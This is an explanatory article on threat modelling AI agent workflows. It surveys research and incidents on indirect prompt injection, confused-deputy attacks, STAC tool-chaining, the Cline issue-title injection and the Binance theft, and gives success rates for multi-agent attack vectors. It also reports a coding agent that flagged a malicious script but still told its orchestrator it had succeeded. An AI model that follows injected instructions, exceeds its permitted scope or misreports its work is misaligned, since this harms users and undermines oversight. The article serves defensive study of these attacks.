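# Threat modelling of multi-component AI workflows, their connections and their fallbacks

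## Components, trust boundaries and threat models

A multi-component AI workflow is software in which one or more language models work with tools, data stores and outside services to finish a task. Examples include a support assistant that reads an email, looks up the order and issues a refund, and a coding assistant that edits files and runs the tests. Threat modelling means systematically examining the design of such a system to find ways an attacker could misuse it, preferably before anyone builds it. Engineers did this for ordinary software long before language models were common, and most of their vocabulary still applies. The model itself is the difficult part because it acts on ordinary prose, and in many workflows much of that prose comes from strangers.

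A review of the model alone will miss most of the system. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) also include prompts, memory, retrieval components, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators in the system. They point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

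### What the parts do

A language model takes in text as a sequence of short units called tokens and generates more text by repeatedly computing a likely next token. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as searching a database, sending an email or running a command. The model only produces a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software around the model parses the request and runs the tool.

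An orchestrator assigns steps to the other components and passes results between them. It may be a fixed program or another agent. A gateway sits between an application and one or more model providers, forwards requests, and often holds the secret keys the providers require.

Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call them. The MCP documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes three roles. The host is the application, which sets permissions and handles the user's consent. It creates clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. Servers offer tools, documents and ready-made prompts. In its July 2026 announcement of a new version, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, so a weakness in the usual way of connecting these parts would affect a great many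 products.

Suppose someone asks an office assistant what the company's files contain about otters. The host combines the question with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the text to the model gateway, which adds a key and forwards it to a provider. The model outputs a request to call the tool "search" with the argument "otters". The host checks that it permits this tool, and the matching client sends the call to the MCP server. Since the July 2026 version, calls don't rely on a session, so each one carries its protocol version and the client's identity. The tool's name also appears in a header, so that a gateway for tool traffic can route or refuse the call without reading the body. The server runs the search and returns some passages. The host adds them to the earlier text and sends everything back through the model gateway, and the model either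 writes an answer or requests another tool.

By then the passages, whoever wrote them, sit in the same text as the developer's instructions and the user's question.

### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as instructions. It is indirect when it arrives through a document, web page or tool result, so the attacker doesn't need access to the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea and tried it on Bing Chat, whose browser sidebar could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when they were invisible to the user. The researchers also listed other routes, such as an email that an assistant will process, a code repository, or a snippet that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chat.

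*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more everyday example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. This resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field and the database executes it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent way to separate the two, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'".

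Developers tag the sections of a current model's input by source, such as system instructions, user messages and tool output, and train the model to give them different levels of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* whether these tags determine how the model represents the text internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activity. They then put real user messages under the tool tag. Across four models, the classifier still gave the "user" role a probability of 76 to 88 per cent, so the text's resemblance to a user message affected the internal representation more than its tag did.

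They then ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file while it summarised a web page, keeping the command fixed and varying the words around it. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70 per cent when it registered most strongly. Some of the surrounding words may also have worked in another way. The four models in the classifier tests had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so applying the mechanism to the largest models is still an extrapolation.

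Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, approach the same problem mathematically. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and a given token starts out as the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one internal vector and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

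error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With TV at 0.9, the best possible guesser is still wrong one time in twenty. Two more steps complete the argument. The model's attention mechanism mixes information from every position it attends to, so untrusted text enters the computation that decides on tool calls. And a finite amount of training cannot certify correct behaviour over the endless ways of encoding one message. No mechanism that works only inside the model can therefore guarantee that irrelevant changes of encoding never alter such decisions.

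The theorem has three limits. Its proof assumes the overlap in the deeper layers, where context has already changed the vectors. It shows that a guarantee is impossible, but not how often attacks work in practice. It also does not apply where software outside the model decides which tool calls go through.

Attacks on the better models usually fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was successfully attacked at least once, with success rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by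 the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. A low success rate is still not the guarantee that a parameterised query gives against SQL injection, and an attacker with a public web form can keep trying.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model for a multi-component AI workflow must specify the assets worth protecting, the attacker's abilities, the entry points through which the attacker can reach the system, and the outcomes the owner wants to prevent. If one of these is missing, the others become hard to interpret. For example, nobody can judge whether an agent is secure without knowing who might attack it.

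The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues is a good example because its rules specify most of this. The assets were things like a user's inbox or code. The attacker could write a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email or a file, and had no other entry point. The unwanted outcome was a specific harmful action, and in most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to give no sign of it. As for abilities, contestants saw the preceding conversation before they wrote anything and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much, so the organisers call their figures an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. The bound does not cover attackers who adapt over several turns, because the competition did not test them.

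*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The paper locates security at the action boundary, meaning the interfaces through which an agent accesses files, commands, networks or stored state. On this view, a forbidden action blocked before execution is not a violation, however thoroughly an attacker has misled the model. The same standard applies whether the action results from an attack, an error or a misaligned goal. Treating the model as untrusted seems the right starting assumption for a multi-component workflow because it doesn't require an estimate of how easily a given model can be misled, which would go out of date with the next release.

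### Data flow diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Engineers usually start looking for entry points by drawing the system. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes the method Microsoft developed, which uses data flow diagrams. These have four basic elements: processes, which compute; data stores, which hold files or records; data flows, which are data in motion; and interactors, which are the people and outside systems at the edges. For security work, Hernan and colleagues add trust boundaries, dotted lines where data or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. They concede that these lines are the most subjective part of the diagram, since someone may be trusted with one task but not another.

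A few rules for data flow diagrams catch common mistakes. Every data store needs something that writes to it and something that reads from it. Data does not move by itself, so the diagram must include a process that moves it. Anything beyond a trust boundary should appear as a generic external entity, because an attacker need not use the official software or follow its protocol.

Once the diagram is finished, the reviewer checks each element against six threat types, whose initials spell STRIDE. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, and the other two columns follow Hernan and colleagues.

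| Threat type | Meaning | Property at stake | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | Processes, interactors |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity | Flows, stores, processes |
| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | Non-repudiation | Processes, interactors |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | Flows, stores, processes |
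| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability | Flows, stores, processes |
| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Authorisation | Processes |

The STRIDE categories overlap, as Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges, so the label a reviewer chooses matters less than whether they noticed the threat. Indirect prompt injection, for example, can fit three categories. A hidden line in a web page looks like spoofing if it passes for the user's words. If it leads the agent to use a tool on the attacker's behalf, that is arguably elevation of privilege, and whatever the agent then sends out is information disclosure.

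A more serious limitation is that reviewing each element separately can find no fault and still miss an attack. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, imagines a review of an office assistant in which every part passes. The mailbox has authentication, the retrieval step filters its inputs, access controls protect the model and its instructions, and the tools are restricted to an explicit list of permissions. A message can still enter through the mailbox, steer the model's plan and leave through a permitted tool while every part works as designed. Schneider proposes tracing whole attack paths and drawing the worst of them as attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps that lead to a goal. Hernan and colleagues had already conceded that, for ordinary software, nobody could yet show that parts that are safe individually stay safe in combination, and that threats often appear only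 when someone joins two systems.

### An invented support desk

A made-up workflow illustrates these ideas. A software company has a public form where anyone can open a support ticket and attach files. A reader agent with no tools summarises each ticket. A planner agent takes the summary, consults the company's internal documents through an MCP server, and prepares a reply along with any files the customer needs, such as a patch or a sample configuration. A scanner checks those files for malware and confidential material. An upload tool with its own credential then puts them on a download page outside the company's network. The orchestrator is a plain program that passes results from step to step. Both agents reach their models through a gateway, which holds keys for two providers and switches to a second model when the first does not respond.

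The assets are the internal documents, other customers' tickets, the upload credential, the gateway's keys, and the integrity of the files on the download page. The attacker can open any number of tickets and read the replies, but has no staff account and cannot change the code. The entry points are ticket text and attachments. The company's main concern is that an internal document, or a file the scanner never cleared, could appear on the download page. A lesser concern is that the desk could stop working.

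Its trust boundaries are these:

1. **Public to ticket store.** Strangers write here and the company's software reads.
2. **Reader to planner.** The reader can do nothing except summarise, while the planner can open internal documents. The summary comes from the company's own agent, but its content comes from the ticket.
3. **Internal documents to planner.** Staff-only material enters a prompt that already contains text derived from a stranger's.
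4. **Planner to scanner and upload tool.** The planner makes requests; the scanner has the authority to clear a file and the upload tool to publish it.
5. **Upload tool to download page.** Files leave the company here.
6. **Gateway to first provider.** Prompts go out, sometimes with internal documents inside them, and answers come back.
7. **Gateway to second provider.** The same traffic goes to a different model with its own safeguards, though only when the first provider fails to answer.

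Someone drawing this in a hurry would probably leave out the line between the two agents because both belong to the company. They would probably also leave out the second provider because nothing is sent to it on most days.

### Three kinds of risk

Things can go wrong at this desk even when no component is faulty. The planner is allowed to read internal documents and request uploads because its job requires both, so anyone who manages to steer the planner can do both too. Security engineers use the term lateral movement for an attacker's progress from the first compromised component to others. When the attacker moves through legitimate permissions, there is no bug to patch, so reviewers have to check what each component is allowed to do and whether it needs to.

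An integration vulnerability is a flaw in how two components are joined, and it can exist even when neither component is flawed on its own. For example, a scanner could be right about every file it examines and an upload tool could publish exactly what it receives, but the pair would still be unsafe if they identified files differently. Testing each component separately would not reveal this, so someone has to compare the assumptions built into each component about the other.

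Fallbacks add a further kind of risk. A fallback is a second way to complete a step when the first fails, is overloaded or declines, such as a second model or a way around a tool that has stopped responding. Even if the normal route has sensible permissions and sound connections between components, the fallback may have neither. It can also sit unused for months, so a team that tests only normal operation will learn nothing about it. An attacker who can cause an outage can force the workflow onto the fallback.

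## How attackers move between systems through an agent's permissions

The parts of a system that an attacker can reach directly are rarely the most valuable ones. For example, anyone can write to the support desk's ticket store, but the valuable targets are the internal documents and the right to publish on the download page. Attackers get from one to the other through lateral movement, which *AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) sorts into three forms.

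Network-based movement uses the connections between machines, as when an attacker opens a remote desktop session from a hacked laptop to a server that accepts connections from the office. In identity-based movement, the attacker uses a stolen password, login ticket or access token to access other services as its owner. In agent-mediated movement, the attacker writes text that an agent will read, and the agent then acts on systems it already has valid access to. The attacker doesn't need a network route to those systems or a credential for them.

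Ordinary integration software also holds credentials for several systems, but it does a fixed set of things with them. Schneider argues that agents are different because they combine a wide range of tools, freedom to act without a person approving each step, and a tendency to follow instructions written in prose. Almost any text field can then become an entry point. Schneider describes a demonstration in which researchers put instructions in the descriptive tags attached to a cloud server. An agent whose job was to fix security problems read the tags and called tools outside its intended scope. In a second scenario, the instructions were in the comment box of a shop order, where customers normally write delivery notes. Both were staged, and Schneider calls the second an attack hypothesis, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

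### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learnt the name of the billing file entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

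Hardy finds a problem with each obvious repair. The compiler can't refuse to write in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write in its own directory either, because some people have legitimate access to it. Protecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when written, but became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler an extra permission. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare. The compiler had no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using for a given request.

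Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler doesn't have to work out whether the customer may write there. A customer without a capability for the billing file can't direct the output to it.

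Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents too. They should help, but an agent is less able than Hardy's compiler to distinguish between sources of instructions. The compiler received the customer's file name through a separate slot, so it could distinguish the customer's request from its own housekeeping. A language model receives everything as one stretch of text, and the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that it identifies the source of a passage partly by its style. If the support desk's planner held a single capability covering all internal documents and another for the download page, a persuasive ticket could still get it to use both.

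The scheme works better if ordinary software grants the capabilities for each task. When a ticket arrives, the orchestrator could look up which product the customer owns and give the planner access only to files for that product that the company has already cleared for customers. A misled planner could still send the wrong patch, but it couldn't send the salary spreadsheet.

### Is this only credential abuse?

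Schneider distinguishes the third form from identity-based movement, in which the attacker acquires the credential. In the third form, the attacker never holds the credential but steers the agent that decides how to use it. Schneider draws this distinction in response to a doubt an experienced security engineer might have about whether the third form is new, since it also involves using a token for a purpose its owner never intended, and security teams have dealt with credential abuse for decades.

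For access control, it makes little difference whether an attacker has stolen an agent's token or misled the agent. If the agent can read only one folder, only that folder can leak, so cutting its permissions helps in both cases. The difference matters more for detecting and stopping an attack. A thief often uses a stolen token from an unfamiliar machine or for a service its owner never uses, and revoking the token locks the thief out. A misled agent sends its requests from its usual machine under its usual identity. Revoking its token stops the agent from working, but once it has a new one, it can do the same thing again as soon as it rereads the attacker's text.

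Schneider recommends that every record of an agent's action include the source of its input, how far that source is trusted, the tool call and its arguments, the policy decision, any human approval and any change made in another system. Alerts should trigger when an agent's pattern of behaviour changes, such as when a cloud security agent suddenly starts querying personnel data.

This should work for an agent with a narrow job. It will work less well for a general office assistant, which may have legitimate reasons to open almost anything, or against an attack that stays within the agent's routine. The support desk's planner requests uploads all day, so one more request would look normal. The useful evidence would be a record that a particular stranger's ticket was in the planner's input when it chose that file.

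The forms are also hard to separate. If an agent can run commands or read a stored key, the attacker can make it reveal a credential, and from then on the attack is identity-based. One of Schneider's own examples seems to be identity-based from the start. A flaw in an MCP server for Atlassian's office software let an outsider with no account obtain the server's cloud credentials without having to manipulate a model. Classifying each step of an attack is therefore more useful than classifying the attack as a whole, because a defence that works against one step may not stop the next.

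### The lethal trifecta

Permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. In the best-known combination, which the software developer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta", an agent reads text from untrusted sources, can see private data and is able to send messages to the outside. Schneider dates the term to June 2025 and advises never giving one agent session all three, although any two may be justified.

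To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs one that reads outside text, has access to private data and can send messages. If the agent reads strangers' emails and the company's files but can't send anything, a stranger can mislead it but can't get the files out. If it can read the files and send messages but never sees outside text, a stranger can't instruct it. If it reads and answers messages from strangers but has no access to private data, it has nothing private to leak. When an agent has all three abilities, a sentence in an email can be enough to make it send a file to the email's writer. Schneider cites attack scenarios, documented by the network equipment company Cisco, in which hidden instructions in public GitHub issues led agents connected through MCP to leak data from private code repositories.

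The reader at the support desk has only one of the three, since it receives strangers' text and can only summarise it. The planner has all three. It can open internal documents and request uploads to a public page, and although it never receives the ticket itself, it works from a summary of what the stranger wrote. This is easy to miss because the planner's own settings don't mention the public.

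The trifecta covers only leaks, so it misses an agent that has no outward channel but that an attacker could use to delete records or change code. Schneider's broader test is whether an agent reads from a source that anyone can write to and can also make changes in a privileged system.

### STAC: harm from a series of innocent requests

The order of actions can matter as much as the set of permissions. Suppose a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP file to save space, then to delete the original because the ZIP contains everything. Later the user asks it to delete all the ZIP files, since these are usually old downloads. Each request sounds like tidying up, but the last one destroys the only copy of the application.

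This example comes from *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining) by Li, He and colleagues (2025), who built an automated pipeline to produce such attacks. One language model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the final call reveals the harm. Another runs each call in a simulated environment and repairs any that fail. A third writes innocent-sounding user messages that would lead to every call except the last. The pipeline combines these messages with those calls and their results into a ready-made conversation history, which it gives to the agent under attack. A planning model then sends the agent up to three messages to try to obtain the final call, and a judging model decides whether the attempt succeeded.

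Li and colleagues generated 483 cases in 66 simulated environments, such as banking, travel and office work, and tested them on agents built on eight models. The average attack success rate was 80.0 per cent after the first message and 91.2 per cent after the third. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 87.4 and 93.4 per cent. Magistral-Small had the lowest final rate, at 77.8 per cent. This seems to reflect lack of ability more than caution, since the model refused in at most about 3 per cent of cases.

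These figures show only whether an agent would take the last step, because the pipeline had already written the earlier tool calls into the conversation. Those earlier steps were so ordinary, though, that most agents would probably have taken them too.

On 390 of the cases, a single message aimed at the same harmful goal succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95.1 per cent for STAC. The prepared history and extra attempts together added about 22 percentage points, so most of STAC's success didn't depend on them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current models.

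Unlike most prompt injection tests, STAC assumes that the attacker is the user, who can talk to the agent over several turns. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers controlled only part of one outside document. A stranger writing to the support desk falls somewhere in between, because they can't talk to the agent directly but can submit as many tickets as they like. To reproduce STAC, the stranger would need the planner to remember earlier tickets, or one ticket to leave a change that a later one could exploit.

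Li and colleagues also tested defences on the GPT-4.1 agent, all of them extra instructions in its prompt. The best told the agent to weigh harms against benefits over the whole conversation before each tool call. It cut the attack success rate after the first message from 87.4 to 58.6 per cent, but as the attacker rephrased the request, the rate rose back to 86.7 per cent by the third message. Refusals fell from 29.8 to 5.8 per cent over the same three messages.

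Prompts of this kind rely on the model to notice that an attacker is misleading it. Ordinary software could stop the patent attack without judging anyone's intentions if it tracked which files were the last remaining copies. It would need a record of earlier actions, because a filter that checks one tool call at a time would find only a request to delete some ZIP files.

### The Cline compromise

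Cline is an open-source coding agent that runs in programmers' editors and on the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an automated job to their GitHub project that had Anthropic's model Claude read each new issue (a public bug report or request) and prepare a first response. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) described how a stranger could start by writing an issue title and end up able to publish Cline itself.

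The route crosses six boundaries:

1. From the public to the prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the job pasted its title directly into the model's instructions.
2. From the prompt to a command line. The job allowed the model to run commands. A title that posed as an error message could get it to install a software package of the attacker's choice. Packages can run a script during installation, so the attacker's code would start before the model had a chance to inspect it.
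3. From the issue job to the shared cache. The job could read the project's code but not change it. However, it shared a cache of saved files with the other jobs on the project's main branch. Nobody can overwrite an entry in this cache, but GitHub discards the least recently used entries once the total passes 10 gigabytes. An attacker could fill the cache with junk and then save tampered files under the names that had become free.
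4. From the cache to the nightly release. At about 2 a.m. UTC a different job fetched software libraries from the cache and published a test version of Cline. Tampered libraries would run inside that job, which held the publishing tokens.
5. From test versions to real ones. The tokens for test releases could also publish production releases. Two editor marketplaces tie their tokens to the publisher and not to a particular product, and on npm, a public registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package name for both.
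6. From the registries to programmers' machines. Many editors install updates automatically, and Cline had recently celebrated five million installations.

Only the first two steps depend on a language model. The later steps run the attacker's own code and use techniques that were already well known. Khan argues that the agent gave outsiders an easy way into a release system that they could previously reach only by contributing code, compromising a maintainer or attacking the build jobs directly.

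Khan demonstrated the model's part of the attack chain in a copy of the repository, where Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. The case for the remaining steps relies on Cline's published job settings, the behaviour of GitHub's cache, and a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had written and used successfully against other projects. This is good evidence that the route was open, but Khan did not follow it as far as Cline's live publishing tokens.

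*Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (GitHub Advisory Database, GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7, 2026) describes the release of an altered version of Cline's command-line program. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, an unauthorised party used a compromised npm token to publish version 2.3.0. The only change was an added script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The advisory rates the severity as low and doesn't explain how the intruder got the token.

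In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports finding a deleted issue from 28 January in a public archive of GitHub activity. The issue's title contained an instruction for the model to install a package from the attacker's copy of Cline. The wording closely followed tests that Khan had run in a public repository. Khan had also noticed that several of Cline's nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of Khan's own cache tool.

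The injected title is on record, and the failed jobs suggest that someone tampered with the cache, but there is no record of the token being stolen. Bargury is highly confident that the account behind the issue also published the package, though this is an inference from the sequence of events. The injected issue was opened twelve days before Khan's disclosure of 9 February, which came eight days before the bad release. These dates contradict the common impression, also given by Schneider's account, that the intruder learnt the method from the disclosure.

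Khan had first reported the problem to Cline on 1 January and had followed up several times without a useful answer. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes of the public disclosure and began replacing its tokens, but someone deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the exposed one didn't appear there. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

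Cline closed the agent's route in half an hour, but that made no difference because the attacker already had the token and the attack was by then identity-based. This is the practical reason for classifying an attack step by step.

The later steps of the attack left ordinary traces. StepSecurity, a software security firm, pointed out that a user account had published Cline version 2.3.0 by hand, without the signed record of origin that legitimate releases carry. This complicates Schneider's claim that standard security monitoring would have flagged none of the attack, though the claim may be true of the moment when the model read a title and ran a command.

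Khan recommended three measures, each of which could have broken the chain. Without command-line access, the model could not have started the attacker's code. If the release job had not used the cache, the tampered files would not have reached it. If test releases had used a separate publisher and package name, the stolen tokens would not have given access to the real product. Cline considers letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It removed the issue-reading jobs, stopped using the cache wherever publishing credentials are present, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific automated job.

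### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, partly by moving through one of the company's own AI tools. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea has denied it (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*). The sequence below follows Binance's own findings, as reported in Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

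| Date | What the attackers did | Did the step use AI? |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got a wallet engineer, A, to install a tampered developer tool through a search advert. Binance replaced the computer and credentials, but the attackers had learnt who worked on the wallets. | No |
| September | Held fake job interviews with another engineer, B, who downloaded a malicious "assignment" to a work computer. | No |
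| 20 October | Used B's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the computers of A and a second wallet engineer, C. | Yes |
| After gaining access to A's computer | Found a token there that allowed them to deploy software. | No |
| 29 October | Logged on to C's computer, used the credentials stolen from A and ran a script that started the transfers. | No |

Greig adds that engineer A had been trying to install a popular AI coding tool in June. In that step, AI was only the bait, and the attackers otherwise relied on deception, malware and stolen credentials. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert also described the company's own AI tools as part of the hack.

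Even on 20 October, the attackers may not have needed AI. Binance describes this part of the attack as "compromised internal AI tooling", which leaves open what happened. The attackers may have posed as engineer B and asked the tool to act on the other machines, in which case it was a confused deputy. Or they may have exploited an ordinary bug in the software around the model, in which case the model hardly matters. Binance has since rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which is consistent with the tool having had too much access but doesn't settle what happened. A conventional remote administration program with the same access might have served the attackers just as well.

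In both attacks, an AI tool (Cline's issue reader and Binance's tool) let the attacker cross one early boundary, and the attacker used a stolen token to do most of the damage. At Binance, that boundary was between the computer of an engineer who was apparently outside the wallet team and the computers of two people on the team. A data flow diagram would have missed this connection if it treated the AI tool as office software and showed no line from it to the wallet engineers' machines.

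## How compromise passes between agents and services

The Cline and Binance attackers soon moved on to stolen tokens, but a compromise can also stay among the agents and spread through the text they send each other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, opens with an example in which six agents process financial documents. One of them, the compliance agent, checks results against regulations. A tool sends this agent a response containing an instruction to drop its constraints and approve every request. The agent follows the instruction and sends an approval to the orchestrator, which passes it on without checking it again.

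A filter on user input would miss this, because the instruction came in through a tool. A filter on the orchestrator's incoming messages might miss it too, because the orchestrator receives only an approval, with no suspicious instruction in it, from the component that normally issues approvals.

### The composition argument

The example illustrates a more general argument that safe components can form an unsafe workflow. It has three premises:

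1. Each component checks only what reaches it.
2. No component sees the whole task.
3. Later components trust the output of earlier ones.

If all three premises hold, a harmful plan can get through as long as each piece looks acceptable to the component that receives it. The argument supports only the claim that this can happen, which one working example is enough to prove. Experiments are needed to find out whether it happens often and whether dividing a job among several agents makes it more likely. Each premise also faces a serious objection.

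Most components check only what reaches them, but a narrow check may be enough, because harm eventually requires some component to act, and that component can refuse. A browser's password manager has no information about the user's plans, yet it won't offer an Amazon password to a site at a different address. This argument for placing security at the action boundary is convincing wherever a simple rule can identify the bad action. It is weaker when the harm depends on earlier events, as in the STAC attack on the patent application. It also fails if the rule relies on a corrupted input, as when a payment tool checks only that a compliance approval exists and the approval itself is corrupted.

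In practice, an orchestrator mostly sees other agents' reports rather than the whole task. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes runs in which a coding agent identified a script as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the script. A designer could add a monitor that reads everything, but sharing every message with every agent exposes them all to the attacker's text. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested an instruction that copies itself from agent to agent, and its success rate was about 20 per cent lower when agents saw only part of the message history.

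The best objection to the argument is that designers choose how far one agent trusts another, so a chain of agents offers several chances to stop an attack. If each of four agents independently lets a bad instruction through 80 per cent of the time, the instruction gets past all four only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Lee and Tiwari found that, with partial histories, a single agent that resisted was enough to break the chain. But agents that run on the same model are likely to fall for the same text, so their failures aren't independent. An instruction may also look more legitimate each time an agent restates it. Verifying the sender doesn't help much either. In the compliance example, the approval really came from the compliance agent, so it would pass the orchestrator's check.

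### The 14 attack vectors

Paul and Nandy sort the ways an attacker can enter such a system into four categories and 14 vectors. They assume the attacker controls none of the agents but can write something that at least one of them will process. For each vector, they prepared 50 malicious inputs, reworking the ones that failed in early rounds, and counted a success when the target agent did something outside its permitted scope.

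| Entry point | Vector | What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Instruction override | The user's text overrides the orchestrator's standing instructions | 22% |
| User input | Role impersonation | The text imitates a system message | 18% |
| User input | Task hijacking | The text redefines the task partway through | 16% |
| Tool output | Document poisoning | A retrieved document contains instructions | 48% |
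| Tool output | API response injection | An outside service's reply contains instructions | 44% |
| Tool output | Schema drift | A tool's output gains a new field that carries instructions | 38% |
| Tool output | Tool metadata poisoning | A tool's description steers the choice of tools | 42% |
| Agent messages | Response poisoning | A compromised agent puts instructions in its output | 36% |
| Agent messages | Context window pollution | Long replies push the receiver's standing instructions out of its input | 28% |
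| Agent messages | Format mimicry | An agent's output imitates a system message | 34% |
| Agent messages | Delegation chain manipulation | An agent requests work from agents outside the intended path | 26% |
| Orchestrator | Routing manipulation | The orchestrator sends work to an unsuitable agent | 32% |
| Orchestrator | Result aggregation poisoning | One agent's output corrupts the combined result | 28% |
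| Orchestrator | Termination suppression | The orchestrator fails to stop a compromised run | 24% |

Attacks through tool output succeeded most often, at an average of 43 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for messages between agents. The taxonomy is probably more useful than the rates. Paul and Nandy ran each vector on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported only the highest rate, so each figure describes the most vulnerable of three fairly old models. Each rate also covers only one vector. A tainted approval has to mislead the compliance agent and then get past the orchestrator, and the paper gives no rate for the whole sequence.

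A single agent that read the same tool response could also approve the wrong request, so Paul and Nandy's claim that this kind of failure cannot occur in a single-model system seems too strong. A second agent adds a point at which text from an outsider becomes a trusted component's verdict.

### Messages, summaries, memory and delegation

Besides results, agents send status reports and error messages, which Triedman and colleagues call metadata, and an orchestrator uses these to decide what to do next. In their attack, a user asks the system to open a file or web page whose contents imitate an error message, falsely stating that the file must be run before anyone can read it. The file-reading agent passes this on as the result of its task, and the orchestrator asks another agent to run the file. Triedman and colleagues describe the sub-agents as confused deputies that launder the attacker's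 request into a trusted report.

Researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. When the attack began on a web page, the systems ran the attacker's code in 45 to 64 per cent of trials, averaged across models, while older prompt injection templates succeeded in at most 1 per cent. The GPT-4o results come closest to showing that individually safe components can form an unsafe system. GPT-4o never ran such code when the user asked for it directly, yet systems using GPT-4o ran it in 58 to 90 per cent of trials. The two Gemini models never refused the direct request, so they weren't safe components on their own. In one run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, the file-reading agent wrote some with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it.

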